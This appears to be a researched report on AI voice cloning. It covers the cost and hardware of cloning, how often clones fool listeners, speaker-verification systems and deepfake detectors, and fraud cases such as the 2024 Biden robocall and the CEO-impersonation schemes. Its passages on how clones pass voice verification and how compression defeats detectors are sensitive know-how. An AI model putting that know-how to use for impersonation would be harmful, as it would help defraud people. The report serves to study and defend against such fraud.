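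Most clones also reproduce the sound of the sample's microphone and room, so a voice cloned from a phone recording sounds like a phone recording. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes a hosted system that keeps the voice but takes the acoustics from a picture of the place where the speaker is supposed to be. Customers cloning their own voices preferred it to ElevenLabs v4 in 62% of blind votes.

Speakers can also deliberately spoil a recording for cloning by adding barely noticeable noise before they publish it. Jin and colleagues found that one tool for this, SafeSpeech, disrupted most of the models they tested. Ordinary noise removal only partly restored the clones made from recordings protected with a variant of SafeSpeech.

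### Hardware, money and skill

VoxCPM2 has two billion parameters and needs about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. On an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, it generates a minute of speech in about 18 seconds, or 8 seconds with faster software. The downloadable version of Voxtral needs 16 gigabytes. In Mistral AI's own measurements, it takes about six seconds per minute of speech and starts after 70 milliseconds, though only in its preset voices. Kyutai's Pocket TTS, a smaller model, clones voices without a graphics card. Fast cloning on a gaming card was already possible by February 2025, when The Decoder's *Zonos can clone your voice and is open source* (2025) reported that Zyphra's free model Zonos could clone a voice from seconds of audio and ran faster than real time on an RTX 4090.

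For someone who already owns such a card, a clone costs almost nothing. VoxCPM2 takes 18 minutes to generate an hour of speech. At the card's rated maximum of 450 watts, that uses about 0.14 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents. Fine-tuning adds little to the cost. Saygili and colleagues needed about two minutes of training per voice on an A100, a data-centre card, and three to four and a half minutes for the whole job. Renting the card for that long would cost less than 25 cents at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Customers of hosted services don't need their own hardware and usually pay a subscription or a rate based on the amount of speech.

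Even training a new cloning model is affordable for a small company. Four people trained Alania-2's weights from scratch in roughly 210 hours on H200 cards, using VoxCPM2's design and its ready-made audio codec. Good recordings of real Turkish speech were scarce, so they used VoxCPM2 to generate 16,423 of the 18,195 hours of training audio. One H100 card produced 83 seconds of audio per second, so that step took about 200 card-hours or more. At the same assumed price, the computing comes to roughly $1,200, excluding salaries, failed attempts and discarded clips.

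Running a downloaded model takes some familiarity with Python, but VoxCPM2 and Zonos also come with a graphical interface that lets users avoid writing code. The remaining work is generating a good clip. King describes current systems as very natural but less predictable and less stable than older methods, and the VoxCPM Team warns that a user who asks for a particular style may need up to three attempts.

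### Use in a live call

A caller can't discard a bad take the way someone preparing a recording can. For example, Alania-2, a service built partly for telephone assistants, splits long texts into pieces and checks every piece after the first before sending it. It regenerates pieces with faults such as long pauses, but if waiting would interrupt playback, it sends the piece unchecked.

The delay in generating speech is no longer much of an obstacle. A cloned voice in Alania-2 starts speaking 109 milliseconds after the service receives the text, excluding network time. Somebody still has to type the reply, or another program has to recognise what the other person said and write an answer, which adds more delay.

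Voice conversion avoids that step because the caller just talks. According to *Expose Your Disguise* (2026), streaming systems now convert speech with a delay of under 100 milliseconds. The paper also argues that text-to-speech is unsuitable for live fraud because its delivery is less nuanced.

Voice conversion can also run on ordinary hardware. *RT-VC* (2025) describes a public demonstration that visitors used through a web browser while an ordinary server processor converted the sound in 15-millisecond pieces. Visitors could switch mid-sentence between ten target voices, none of them from the training data. They could not add a voice of their own, and the server could handle only one visitor at a time.

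A phone line also degrades the clone. Jin and colleagues simulated seven kinds of compression and transmission, and the telephone's narrow frequency band changed the sound most. But a phone line limits genuine voices to the same band, so this doesn't necessarily put a clone at a disadvantage.

### What is still difficult

Cloning works less well in languages with less training data, though the problem is more with the words than with the voice. In one multilingual test, *VoxCPM2* reports 2.3% of words wrong in English and 0.7% in German, but 13.0% in Arabic and 19.7% in Hindi. Voice similarity varied much less, at 0.85 in English, 0.79 in Arabic and 0.86 in Hindi. Some of the word errors may be the speech recogniser's, since a separate test with a different recogniser found only 0.8% of characters wrong in Hindi.

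These gaps can close quickly. In the first of those tests, an ElevenLabs model got more than 73% of the words wrong in both Thai and Vietnamese. ElevenLabs v3 got 3.4% wrong in Thai and 4.1% in Vietnamese when the Qwen team tested it on other sentences in 2026.

A clone also sounds less like the person when it speaks a language that isn't in the sample. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* reports an average drop in likeness of about 0.05. The drop was much larger for Alania-2, whose clones scored only 0.41 when the sample was in English and the output in Turkish. A model nearly five times its size, trained further on the same data, scored 0.64.

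The evidence on accents is weaker. Jin and colleagues tested 40 speakers of English with 12 accents and found the largest average distortion for Indian accents. Several accents had only one speaker, so the study can't reliably rank them.

Cloned voices are less reliable at emotional speech, which matters for fraud because scam robocalls are full of urgency and reassurance. Jin and colleagues had the models read scripts from real scam robocalls and used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether the voice matched the emotion of the text. The match was worse than for neutral sentences and varied more from model to model. Alania-2 cannot whisper or speak slowly.

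Numbers and symbols cause trouble too. Without software to write digits out as words, Alania-2 failed on all 96 test sentences that contained them, losing an essential detail such as an amount or a date in each. With that software, it got 86 right. The Qwen team compared six models on a harder set of codes, prices, abbreviations and formulas. The best, the team's own, read 65.7% of the English items correctly.

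The difference between good and poor models is clear in long passages. When the Qwen team had models read English texts of about two minutes in one go, VoxCPM2 got 3.2% of the words wrong, while Dots.TTS, another free model, got 29% wrong.

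## How often clones fool people, voice-recognition systems and detectors

Similarity scores and word error rates measure a clone's quality, not how often it deceives people. Researchers test deception in two main ways. Some play listeners one voice at a time and ask whether it is human or computer-generated. Others play two recordings and ask whether the same person is speaking. A clone can pass one test and fail the other. Tang and Groh (2026) point out in *VIPBench* that a clone may be indistinguishable from a real recording and still not sound like its target. Neither test settles whether a clone would pass in a real phone call, because nobody there has asked the listener to judge the voice.

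### Whether clones sound human

For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues cloned the voices of 40 English speakers with ElevenLabs' instant service, using about four minutes of read sentences for each. Fifty listeners in the United Kingdom judged whether each of 80 short clips, half of them clones, was human or AI-generated. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In a second experiment, which added 40 synthetic voices that didn't imitate anyone, the figures were 70% and 72%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

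The clips were the same in both experiments, so the clones themselves didn't improve. Listeners seem to judge a voice partly by the other voices in the test. The voices that imitated nobody passed as human only about 40% of the time, and the clones and the real people sounded more convincing next to them. Listeners labelled 81% of real voices human in a test without clones, but only 62% of the same recordings in a test with clones. The share of clones that pass therefore means little without the share of real voices that pass in the same test.

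Listeners did better in an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. The researchers used the same ElevenLabs function to clone the voices of 220 people in the United States, each from the first two of 32 short recordings. They played single clips, half of them clones, to 300 listeners, who correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The listeners judged the other 39.2% of clones to be real, which is 28 points below the rate for real voices. The gaps in the experiments by Lavan and colleagues were four and two points.

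The difference probably comes from how the researchers prepared the clips. Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, breaths and hesitations from both real and cloned recordings, and regenerated clones that had obvious faults. They reasoned that someone trying to deceive people would also choose the good clips. Barrington and colleagues did much less editing, and some of their speakers were answering open questions. The six recordings that all 300 listeners classified correctly were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and "ums".

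Spontaneous speech also seems harder to fake than reading aloud. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (2025), López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues played ElevenLabs clones to 28 Spanish listeners, who identified as fake 71.1% of the clones of Spanish celebrities talking in interviews, but only 51.4% of the clones of Spanish audiobook narrators. In a small follow-up by Barrington and colleagues, median accuracy was 76.7% for unscripted clips and 56.7% for scripted ones, but the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

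| Experiment | Real voices judged human | Clones judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with other synthetic voices | 72% | 70% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 67.4% | 39.2% |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish audiobooks | 62.6% | 48.6% |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish interviews | 77.5% | 28.9% |

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies, many of which found human accuracy between 60% and 80%. The choice of synthesis system alone could change accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Several of the studies used fakes from collections dating from 2017 to 2021, so they probably overstate how well people would detect current clones.

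### Whether clones sound like the right person

Barrington and colleagues played a separate group of 304 listeners pairs of clips with different words and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning that some voices might be AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the median listener answered "same" 83.3% of the time, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of about 80%. The median was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11.1% for clips of two different people matched for similar voices.

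In a much larger test, published in November 2026, Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on recordings of 100 American public figures. About two thirds of the judgments concerned artificial blends of two people's voices, and 4,024 compared a real recording with a clone of the same speaker. The clones came from Sonic 3, a commercial system from Cartesia. Listeners answered "same" rather than "different" in 59% of the comparisons with clones.

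The 41% overstates how often people detect clones, because listeners also answered "different" 31% of the time when both recordings were real and came from the same person. People sound different from one interview to the next, and a listener who doesn't know them can easily mistake that variation for a change of speaker.

The experiment can separate this ordinary confusion from the effect of cloning. For each speaker, Tang and Groh had listeners compare one fixed reference recording with a second real recording, and also with a clone made from that second recording. Replacing the real recording with its clone lowered the share of "same" answers by ten points, from 69% to 59%. Listeners would presumably have given most of the remaining "different" answers to the real recording too.

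Two different people got "same" answers 26% of the time, which gives a floor for comparison. On a scale where a different person scores 0 and a second real recording scores 1, the clone scores

$$\frac{59-26}{69-26}\approx 0.77.$$

The same calculation with the medians from Barrington and colleagues gives

$$\frac{83.3-11.1}{100-11.1}\approx 0.81.$$

The two experiments agree much better than their headline figures suggest, though the comparison is rough because one reports averages and the other medians. In both, a clone was much closer to the real speaker than to a similar-sounding stranger, but still measurably different from the real speaker.

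| Pair of recordings | "Same" answers, Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same" answers, Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | – | 91% |
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83.3% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11.1% | 26% |

The raw figures likely differ partly because of recording conditions. Each speaker in the study by Barrington and colleagues recorded every clip through the same web application, probably with the same microphone and in the same room. Tang and Groh took clips from separate interviews and podcasts. When they took both clips from a single recording, "same" answers rose to 91%, much closer to the other study's result. Clones usually copy the sound of the microphone and room, so matching conditions would have helped the clones as well as the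 real voices.

Barrington and colleagues excluded listeners who failed an attention check, while Tang and Groh excluded nobody. Tang and Groh's ten most active listeners gave 30% of the judgments. In their different-speaker pairs, the two voices always shared a gender, an age group and a broad accent group, which made confusion more likely.

Some clones also fooled far more listeners than others. For 26% of the clone pairs, most listeners answered "different", and for another 16% the vote was tied. When both recordings were real and came from the same person, most listeners answered "different" for 17% of pairs. Someone who can generate several clones and choose the best one may therefore fool listeners more often than the average suggests.

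### Familiar voices and divided attention

In both identity experiments, the listener heard a genuine recording just before or after the clone. Someone who answers the phone can compare the voice only with memory, but may have known the speaker for decades. The experiment by Tang and Groh provides little evidence about that situation, because in 78% of the judgments the listener could not identify the reference speaker from a list of four names.

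Earlier research on real voices found that people recognise a speaker across different recordings better if they know that speaker. With clones, the evidence is mixed. López-Jareño and colleagues asked listeners whether they knew each Spanish celebrity's voice. Accuracy was 76.7% for familiar voices and 73.9% for unfamiliar ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They contrast this with a 2021 survey by Wenger and colleagues, in which 200 people were correct about 50% of the time with unfamiliar voices and about 80% with familiar ones. The cloning systems of 2021 were worse, so listeners who knew the speaker may have had more faults to notice. The later study had only 28 listeners, so it could also have missed a moderate benefit from familiarity.

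In one study that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed, participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew and recognised it as fake only 37% of the time. They could choose among five answers, including "no idea", so this figure should not be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

In interviews for *It's not a representation of me* (2025), a study of accents in synthetic speech, eight people said that an ElevenLabs clone of their own voice was indistinguishable from their recording. One noticed that the clone reproduced their stumbles over words. These people knew they were hearing a clone, so their impressions are not the results of a blind test. A celebrity's or professor's voice is also a poor substitute for a close relative's, and López-Jareño and colleagues call for experiments with friends and acquaintances.

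Gohsen and colleagues tested whether distraction makes people easier to fool. They fine-tuned a free model on at least an hour of speech from each of four British and American newsreaders, then edited the output by hand to remove faults. Thirty participants listened to about 15 seconds of each newsreader's real voice and then classified clips of 11 to 15 seconds. For half of the clips, they also watched a stream of digits and had to press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

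The participants were right 68% of the time without the digits and 66% with them, not a significant difference. They were right 75% of the time when the clips accompanied news footage that did not show the speaker. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus may help some people concentrate. Practice might also have helped, since the footage always came last, although accuracy had risen only slightly between the first two rounds.

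This doesn't show that distraction is harmless. The digit task was easy, and 19 of the 30 participants found it no harder than listening alone. Their results with clones also varied more (the standard deviation rose from 17 to 24 points), so the task may have hurt some people and helped others. Above all, the participants were still trying to spot fakes. Someone who is worried about a relative in trouble, or busy with a colleague's urgent request, may not consider that the voice could be fake.

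### Whether a clone would pass in a real call

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions closer to those of a phone scam. The researchers wrote four openings for scam calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize. Two American men and two synthetic voices delivered each script in calm and urgent versions, with the same "ums" and pauses. The 22 participants classified 37.5% of the clips correctly. Most of them labelled six of the eight AI clips human, and five of the eight human clips AI.

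The experiment used only two human speakers, so a result below 50% may just mean that those two men sounded stilted when they read a script. The synthetic voices were stock voices, not clones, so the experiment did not test whether a synthetic voice can sound like someone the listener knows. It does suggest that pauses and filler words, which the participants often relied on, are poor evidence that a caller is human.

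A clone could be more or less convincing in a real call than in these experiments. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool outside the laboratory, because participants in an experiment give the voice their full attention. A phone line also removes some of the sound that might reveal faults. However, a caller has to answer questions as the real person would, and a cloned voice doesn't help with that. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping the caller talking and asking open-ended questions, since their listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. Their speakers weren't responding to the listener, though, so the experiment didn't test this advice directly.

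Recognising that something is wrong doesn't always protect people either. Bhatti and colleagues cite research by Tu and colleagues in which people often complied with scam calls despite expressing suspicion. They also cite controlled experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues, in which an automated calling system obtained sensitive information from a substantial share of people. Measuring what people disclose is closer to measuring harm than asking them to judge a voice, but disclosure depends on the caller's story and persuasion as well as how the voice sounds. A real call can therefore succeed with an imperfect clone, and a listener can guard against even a perfect one by hanging up and calling back.

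### How speaker verification makes its decision

Some banks and government services use a caller's voice as proof of identity. The customer first records some speech, from which the system computes a speaker embedding. On a later call, it computes a new embedding and compares the two, typically by their cosine similarity, $s$. The system accepts the caller if $s$ is at least as high as a threshold, $\tau$. (Some cloning services use a similar comparison as a consent check.) The operator has to choose the threshold, and any choice allows two kinds of error:

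$$\text{false acceptance rate}=P(s\ge\tau\mid\text{someone else is speaking})$$

$$\text{false rejection rate}=P(s<\tau\mid\text{the customer is speaking})$$

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more customers, because illness, mood and the phone they use can change how they sound. For example, a threshold of 0.5 might admit one impostor in 1,000 and reject one customer in 100, while a threshold of 0.6 might admit one impostor in 10,000 but reject one customer in 20. A bank may prefer the stricter setting for large transfers and the looser one for checking a balance.

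Researchers often summarise a voice-recognition system's accuracy by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. On pairs of real recordings, the four most accurate of the 11 speech models that Tang and Groh tested had equal error rates between 1.5% and 1.9%. A bank would normally choose a much stricter threshold than the one used to calculate the equal error rate.

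A voice-recognition system's false acceptance rate usually measures how often it accepts impostors who speak in their own voices. Most of them score low because their voices differ from the customer's. Cloned speech is made to resemble the customer's voice, so it scores in the customer's usual range. A system that accepts only one human impostor in 10,000 may still accept most clones.

### Speaker verification against clones

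In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested cloned voices against a speaker verifier. They trained the verifier using a widely used published design and set its threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%. They then trained three freely available voice-cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers and ran the clones through the verifier.

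| Cloning system | Average similarity to the speaker | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 (text-to-speech) | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS (text-to-speech) | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| RVC (voice conversion) | 0.558 | 43.1% |

The verifier accepted clones thousands of times more often than it was set to accept other people. This experiment used a research model, not the commercial verification systems mentioned in the paper's abstract, so the rates don't apply directly to any bank's system. The clones were also fine-tuned on far more audio than the few seconds that zero-shot systems need, so the experiment doesn't show how often a clone made from a voicemail greeting would get through.

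Raising the threshold would help only up to a point. Hong and colleagues don't state the threshold they used, but the acceptance rates suggest it was between about 0.56 and 0.60, if the similarity scores are spread evenly around their averages. They say two genuine recordings of one person usually score between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.68 would still admit about half of the Bert-VITS2 clones and would reject every genuine caller who scored between 0.6 and 0.68.

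Tang and Groh tested whether speech models could match each clone to its source speaker and tell it apart from other speakers. Accepting the clone as its source counted as correct. The four best models had equal error rates of 3.0% to 4.6%, which means that they matched at least 95% of the clones to the people they imitated. Listeners matched the same clones 59% of the time. The models' thresholds were much looser than the one Hong and colleagues used, but the gap between models and listeners is still large.

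One likely reason is that listeners can use rhythm and speaking rate, which speaker embeddings capture poorly, as Carbonneau and colleagues found. Tang and Groh propose training speaker models on human judgments so that a system could flag clones that people would reject, though it would still miss clones that also convince people.

Deployed systems have failed too. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* describes how, in March 2023, a reporter for Guardian Australia passed the voice check on an Australian government account with a clone made from four minutes of speech. The agency responsible had advertised that its system could detect whether a live person was speaking. This single case doesn't establish how often such an attack would work. Hong and colleagues conclude that a voice should be only one of several proofs of identity.

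### Automatic detectors on compressed phone audio

Unlike a speaker verifier, a detector looks for traces of synthesis regardless of who is speaking, so in principle it can reject a clone that matches the customer's voice perfectly. Phone audio makes detection harder because compression can remove those traces or add distortions that resemble them.

The standard tests come from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions. According to *Spooftral* (2026), the 2021 edition has one set of recordings compressed with telephone codecs, the methods used for calls, and another compressed with media formats such as MP3. Hong and colleagues trained a detector on Mandarin clones and tested it on both sets, which are in English. Its equal error rate was 3.48% on the telephone set and 4.59% on the media set.

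The more recent ASVspoof 5 also includes transmission codecs. A detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had error rates between 2.88% and 3.49% under most of them, and 4.48% under the heaviest compression. Its error rate varied more with the method used to produce the fake, from 0.48% to 7.74%. Four commercial detectors did better, with error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on ASVspoof 5, according to an academic ranking cited in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026). That paper's own detector classified at least 99.69% of recordings correctly under each of 12 transmission conditions.

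Other tests give much worse results:

- Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested a simple detector based on 36 measurements of the sound. Its error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the compression differed from that in its training data. A version with only four stable measurements rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but ended up hardly more accurate.
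- Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, compressed recordings with MP3, AAC or Opus, a format common in internet calls. At 12 kilobits a second, one strong detector's error rate rose from 0.24% to 7.33% on one set of recordings and from 7.46% to 27.43% on another. At 96 kilobits a second, compression made little difference.

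*Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) likewise found that several detectors got worse as the bitrate fell. Some codecs also made genuine speech look fake, while another hid the evidence that a recording was fake.

Mistaking genuine speech for fake is a serious problem for a phone company or bank, since nearly all its callers are genuine. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) traced its detectors' poor results on ASVspoof 5 to compressed recordings of real speech rather than to any particular type of fake. Abdullah and colleagues found the same weakness with neural codecs, which some cloning systems use to produce sound but which can also compress ordinary calls. Some developers train detectors to treat traces of these codecs as signs of forgery. One such detector had an error rate of 1.01% on uncompressed audio and 51.2% after neural compression, no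 better than guessing. The seven detectors that Abdullah and colleagues tested had an average error rate of 28.67% after neural compression. Their training method, which teaches a detector to give the same answer before and after compression, reduced the average to 12.77%.

Detectors can also make more errors on speech from new cloning systems. Hong and colleagues trained a detector that had an error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three systems in its training data, but 24.84% on 326 recordings that included speech from eight other systems. Most of those eight were closed or available only as demonstrations, so outsiders had little of their output to train on. Background noise raised the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training on distorted recordings brought it down to 2.55%. Developers can prepare a detector for noise and known codecs this way, but they can't train it on the output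 of a system that doesn't exist yet.

Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a clone. A detector with a 1% error rate would probably catch it, but would also flag about 100 genuine calls. With a 25% error rate, it would flag about 2,500. People who judged as accurately as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study would suspect about 3,260 genuine callers and miss the clone 39% of the time. An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more clones. Alternatively, the operator can use an alarm only as a reason to ask for another proof of identity.

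## Cloned voices used to impersonate public figures and executives

Impersonators combine a cloned voice with a story, and often with a false phone number or forged papers, so it is hard to tell how much the clone contributed. The best-documented case is a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden in January 2024. US investigators obtained the emails, payments and phone records behind it. Later cases involved far more money, but less evidence has been published about the voices.

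### The Biden robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. The voice urged them to save their vote for the November election, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both. The fullest account is in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, fined the organiser, Steve Kramer.

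Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script himself and included "malarkey", a word Biden is known for. He emailed it at 8:57 on the Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew about AI. The magician made the message with ElevenLabs' hosted service and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician's $150 fee on his son's behalf. The software may have cost less.

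To get the message to voters, Kramer gave a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to display someone else's phone number. Fortune (2024) identified the owner of that number as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot. Kramer had found the number in a public campaign-finance filing. He told investigators that people are more likely to pick up when the call comes from their own state. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, the company had placed 9,581 calls.

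The borrowed number also led to the scheme's discovery, because the message invited listeners to ring it if they wanted no more calls. The first puzzled recipient reached Sullivan at about 6:17, two minutes after the calls were due to start, and she had ten more calls by eight o'clock. On Monday morning she reported the message to the state attorney general's office, and the White House confirmed that it was fake.

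An industry group that traces illegal calls identified the carrier, Lingo Telecom, although Kramer had assured the magician that nobody could trace a call with a false number. The companies' records then led to Voice Broadcasting and its client. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. Pindrop, a voice-security company, had separately analysed the audio and concluded that it came from ElevenLabs' software.

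Nobody has established how many people stayed home because of the call, and Biden won the primary easily. The FCC did not need to prove that the call affected the vote, because the law it applied requires only intent to defraud or cause harm.

ElevenLabs could have prevented this recording by refusing to clone the president's voice. Kramer might still have found another way, because the message was only about 100 words long and required no live conversation. A human impressionist could have recorded it, and so could someone with a free cloning model, though probably with a worse likeness in early 2024. But Kramer had less than two days, and he later praised the magician for working fast. A refusal that delayed him by a weekend might have been enough, since the message was useless after Tuesday.

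### Fines, an acquittal and a ruling

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false number. It used the cloned voice as evidence that he meant to deceive. The regulator verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because of the gravity of the case:

$$3{,}000\times\$1{,}000\times 2=\$6{,}000{,}000$$

The FCC also proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, the carrier. Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers and their caller ID information more strictly. It had earlier denied any part in producing the calls and said it had followed all the rules, Fortune reported. Neither penalty applied to ElevenLabs or the magician.

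New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all charges, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that he had never denied organising the calls. Kramer claimed he wanted to provoke regulation, and compared himself to a tester who gets past airport security to expose its flaws. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict doesn't settle whether cloning a candidate's voice breaks the state's election law. The FCC's fine was a separate civil matter.

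On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC also confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. This older law restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" and generally requires the recipient's consent. Kramer's message was a recording, so the restrictions applied to it however the voice was produced. The ruling matters more for software that generates its side of the conversation during the call.

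All these measures apply to people who place or carry calls. They don't restrict voice cloning itself, and they deter only callers whom investigators can find and US authorities can take action against.

### Messages from senior US officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that unknown people had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials, or people who knew them. After using the voice message to build trust, the sender would suggest moving to another messaging platform and send a link that could give the sender access to the target's personal account. The sender could then use the contacts in that account to approach other people.

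The FBI did not identify the officials or the software. It also did not immediately say how many people had received the messages, according to *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* (Vicens, 2025).

A second warning came in December 2025. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dates the activity back to at least 2023, two years earlier than the first warning did. The impostors posed as White House staff, Cabinet members, members of Congress and senior state officials, and also approached officials' relatives and acquaintances. They usually started with a text message and quickly asked to move to an encrypted service such as Signal or WhatsApp. There they discussed a subject the target knew well, or suggested that the target might meet the president or join a company's board.

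Impostors asked some targets for a passport copy, a transfer of money abroad or an introduction to someone else. They asked others for an authentication code, which would let the impostor copy the target's contact list. The FBI has not published how many people complied or how much they lost.

Official advice on spotting such messages is inconsistent. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (June 2025) recommends listening for a flat tone, odd background noises and choppy sentences. The FBI also tells people to listen closely, but warns that a clone can sound nearly identical to the real person. Both agencies also recommend contacting the official through a channel already known to be genuine, which is more useful advice because listeners in experiments often miss clones. Asking a personal question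 can also work, and ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* reports that a Ferrari executive foiled a similar call that way in 2024.

Restricting one company's model would probably have made little difference to this campaign by 2025. The text messages needed no voice model, and a free model would have been good enough for a short voice message, since the sender could discard bad takes. In 2023, when the campaign may have started, there were fewer good substitutes.

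### A voicemail in a Florida officer's voice

A case from October 2026 involved a much less famous person. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports that a resident of Osceola County received a voicemail in the cloned voice of Steve Moser, and that the scammers also used his picture. (The article calls both Moser and Chris Blackmon, who described the scam, the county's sheriff. The local news report it relies on appears to concern a captain in the sheriff's office.) The calls were part of a familiar fraud in which someone posing as an officer tells people there is a warrant for their arrest.

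Blackmon said the scammers had cloned the voice, but the article does not explain how the police knew, name a tool, or report a loss. Similar scams turned up in Georgia and Pennsylvania at about the same time. Reports from those states describe callers who sometimes sounded like local officers, but do not explicitly mention cloning. The resemblance could have come from a cloned voice or from a human caller with a local accent.

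The clone may not have mattered much here, because most residents do not know how a particular officer sounds. A preset voice with a suitable accent, or a confident human caller, could have made the same threat. A clone would help with someone who had met the officer or who looked for a video of him to check. Removing a model's cloning function would therefore have done little to hinder these scammers.

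### Chief executives and their lawyers

Two cases that became public in autumn 2026 followed nearly the same plan. In each, a message about a secret deal came from the head of the company, and then a lawyer called to confirm it.

The first victim was Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message in February that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. Then a caller who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm confirmed the instruction. Molesini had his finance department send €95 million to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong.

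Fideuram noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which recovered about €53 million. Some €36 million is still missing. These two figures add up to €6 million less than the total, so at least one of them is imprecise. All these sums, and the claim that AI produced the lawyer's voice, come from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Both banks declined to comment.

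The fraudsters also supplied 11 forged documents, according to a French trade-press report, *Des escrocs ont utilisé un deepfake vocal généré par IA*. Whether Molesini had ever spoken to the real lawyer isn't public. If he had, the cloned voice may have convinced him. If not, the forged papers and the apparent message from his superior probably did more to convince him, and any fluent voice could have worked on the call.

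In a similar case in Italy in 2025, fraudsters imitated a government minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million. The authorities later recovered the money.

In the second case, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, on 5 November 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that the alleged fraud ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and that losses totaled more than $129 million. The men approached thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. They are awaiting extradition from Spain and the United Kingdom, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

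Prosecutors say the group contacted an employee while posing as the chief executive, asked for help with a confidential transaction, and imitated the executive's voice or face on calls. The fake executive then referred the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm. The group impersonated the lawyer too, and eventually used that identity to give the payment instructions. Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, adds that some of the first messages arrived through electronic signature services such as DocuSign.

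The indictment lists losses for six victims:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |
| Total | $31,943,796 |

These account for about a quarter of the $129 million. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's announcement does not break down the rest. The announcement also does not identify the software or explain how the imitation worked.

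Much of the alleged deception was ordinary acting. Soall mainly played British lawyers, according to prosecutors, and kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", with lines for persuading employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues. An employee who had never met the lawyer would not know how he should sound, so the group needed a cloned voice only for the chief executive.

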